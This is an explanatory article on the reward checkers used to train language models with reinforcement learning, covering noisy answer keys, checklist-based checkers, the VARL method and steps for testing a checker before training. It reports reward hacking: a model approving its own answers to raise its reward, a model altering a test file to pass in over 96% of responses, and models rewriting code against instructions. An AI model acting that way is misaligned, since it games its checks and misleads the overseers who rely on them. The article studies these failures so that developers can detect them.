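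Accuracy alone is a poor guide to a checker's quality, because a program that rejected every answer in this collection would be right 55% of the time. Li and colleagues describe the specialised checkers as strict and the general models as more lenient and more likely to accept wrong answers. Their test used responses from a model that had never trained against these checkers, so it can't show how well the checkers would work once a model began to exploit them.

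### How many wrong keys training can survive

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tested what happens to training when the supervision is poor. They used GRPO on Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on mathematics, science and problems about graphs, in three settings:

1. Scarce data, with as few as 8 training questions.
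2. Noisy rewards, where some answer keys were replaced with the model's own most common wrong answer.
3. Rewards without any key, based either on the model's confidence or on agreement with its own majority answer.

Most models trained with up to 30% wrong answer keys did about as well as with correct ones. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with 70% wrong keys, while Llama models, and Qwen on graph problems, got worse once 50% were wrong. Models may be able to learn despite so many wrong keys because the errors on different questions have little in common, so there is no general trick to learn from them.

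Models may also tolerate inaccurate rewards because training mostly strengthens habits from pretraining, as the sceptics hold. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier work in which training with even random rewards sometimes worked as well as training with correct ones. The Llama model's training score in mathematics was again no warning, since it looked nearly the same at every level of noise.

Removing the answer key altogether was much worse. Models rewarded for confidence collapsed in every case. Majority voting helped only the Qwen models specialised in mathematics. Another Qwen model improved on science for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output, which always matched the majority.

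Rahman and colleagues then tried to improve a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had failed in mathematics. They pretrained one copy on an extra 52 billion tokens of mathematics and left another unchanged. They then applied SFT to each on the same 43,500 problems, using either full reasoning traces or only final solutions. During reinforcement learning with 8 training questions or with majority voting, only the models trained on reasoning traces improved substantially. When 70% of the answer keys were wrong, models trained on traces improved only if they had also received the extra pretraining. Models with that pretraining that were trained on final solutions improved modestly.

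The paper concludes that SFT on explicit reasoning is necessary for generalisation under weak supervision, but its evidence comes from one small model in one subject, and the Qwen models didn't need this training. The result is still a further reason for the usual order of SFT before reinforcement learning. Gold answers and accurate checks can partly replace each other, because a model that already reasons soundly can learn from a less accurate check.

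### A small checker against a large teacher

Many instructions have no answer key. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) splits each instruction into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. "Write exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word 'travel'" becomes three questions, and a response that passes two scores 2/3. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the checklists in advance, and a 20-billion-parameter model judged responses on every item during training.

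The checker's errors were measured on instructions that exact rules can also check. When the 20-billion-parameter model judged whole responses, it accepted 48% of the correct ones and 34% of the wrong ones. When it judged one requirement at a time, it accepted 87% of the requirements that the response met and 28% of those that the response violated. Some of the disagreement between the model and the rules about whole responses may come from defects that the rules don't check for.

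The checklist helps because averaging several verdicts reduces noise. If an instruction has six requirements and the errors are independent, a perfect response scores 0.87 on average, and one with a single violation scores (5 × 0.87 + 0.28) / 6, or about 0.77. That difference of 0.10 is smaller than the 0.14 from a single overall verdict. But the average of six verdicts has a standard deviation of about 0.14, compared with 0.5 for the single verdict, so the difference is more than twice as large relative to the noise.

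The table compares training on rewards with SFT on responses from a 120-billion-parameter model, six times the size of the checker. The model being trained had 7 billion parameters.

| Training | Following instructions (IFEval) | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9% | 87.6% |
| SFT on the 120-billion model's responses | 81.9% | 83.6% |
| Rewards from the 20-billion checker | 84.2% | 89.6% |
| Rewards from the 120-billion checker | 85.0% | 90.2% |
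| Rewards from exact rules | 88.9% | 87.8% |

The 2.3-point lead over SFT on instructions could be chance, since the test has only 541 prompts. The difference in mathematics, which neither method trained on, is less likely to be chance. A checker that misses more than a quarter of violated requirements still produced a gain of 10 points, though exact rules would have added almost 5 more.

However, checking without rules is not necessarily cheap. With eight responses and six requirements, one pass over a question takes 48 verdicts, each with its own reasoning. Even if a verdict cost only a sixth as much as a response from the larger model, the 48 verdicts would cost as much as eight gold answers. In shorter runs with the same checker, the model scored 75.1% on IFEval when trained with its own checklists and 82.4% with DeepSeek-R1's. Writing good checklists is therefore also part of the expense,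 as it is with physicians' marking criteria.

The checker also has to be better than the model it trains. When a frozen copy of the starting model checked the answers, the IFEval score stayed at 73.8%. When the model judged its own answers using the same parameters that were being trained, the score fell to 55.1% in 400 steps, because the model could raise its reward by approving more answers. Adding labelled examples and a penalty for lenient verdicts prevented this and produced a gain of about 3 points in 100 steps.

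### What a correct check leaves out

A checker can grade every response correctly and still not measure much of what people want. Suppose a function that computes an average divides by the wrong number. A programmer would change one expression. A model can rewrite the whole function and still pass the tests, but then the programmer has to review unfamiliar code.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combine the check with human examples. Their method, VARL, trains a second model, the discriminator, to tell human responses from the model's own. The reward is

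$$R = r \cdot D$$

where $r$ is the checker's usual reward of 1 or 0, and $D$ is the discriminator's probability that a person wrote the response. A correct small fix with $D$ = 0.8 earns 0.8, a correct rewrite with $D$ = 0.1 earns 0.1, and a wrong fix earns nothing however human it looks. The discriminator keeps training alongside the model, so a habit that becomes suspiciously common starts to lose reward.

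On 500 buggy programs, VARL raised the share of correct fixes from 50% to 65%, about as much as RLVR, and kept its edits close to the size of human ones. RLVR tended to rewrite the code despite instructions not to. SFT made small edits, but fewer of its fixes were correct. In story writing, where another model's preference served as the check, more than half of the RLVR stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human stories. VARL's stories matched the tone of human stories more closely but won slightly fewer comparisons than RLVR's.

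Examples can also help when a check accepts wrong answers. In a third task, the model had to solve an arithmetic puzzle and return the test file unchanged, but it could pass by altering the file. When ordinary RLVR followed SFT, the model cheated in more than 96% of responses, and a stronger penalty for moving away from the SFT model didn't prevent it. With VARL, the model cheated in about 1% of responses and its real accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, even though a tenth of VARL's examples contained the same cheat.

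VARL needs both a checker and thousands of examples, and training two models against each other can be unstable. When the discriminator read whole stories, it relied mainly on their length, so Damani and colleagues gave it short descriptions of plot, style and tone instead. The results suggest that gold answers can also show qualities that nobody has written into the check, a use that none of the cost calculations include.

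### What to measure before trusting a cheap check

A developer can test a checker before paying for a long training run:

1. **Mark a sample by hand.** Take about 400 responses from the model that will be trained, and have an expert mark them without seeing the checker's verdicts. At two minutes each and \$60 an hour, this costs \$800.
2. **Separate the two errors.** Calculate $a$ and $f$ for each type of question and form of answer. Compare $f$ with the model's success rate on the hardest questions in the training set. If the two are similar, about half of the rewards there will go to wrong responses. Small samples can mislead, since a checker that accepts none of 300 wrong responses may still accept 1% of them in general.
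3. **Try to fool it.** Submit empty responses, lists of every plausible answer and confident nonsense. Then submit correct answers in unusual but equivalent forms. A checker that is itself a model, including a simulator, also needs cases where its own prediction is known to be wrong.
4. **Keep a second measure out of training.** Score a few hundred held-out questions with a stricter method that never supplies rewards. With 500 questions, a fall like the one in Verma's run, from 26.8% to 19.9%, is larger than the 5 points or so that chance would explain. With 36 questions, chance alone could produce a difference of almost 20 points.
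5. **Repeat the marking during training.** The values of $a$ and $f$ describe the responses that the model wrote at the start. Every few hundred steps, an expert should read a fresh sample of accepted responses, looking first at any habit that was rare in the original sample and has since become common. If the training score rises while the expert's marks or the held-out score fall, the developer should stop the run and repair the checker.
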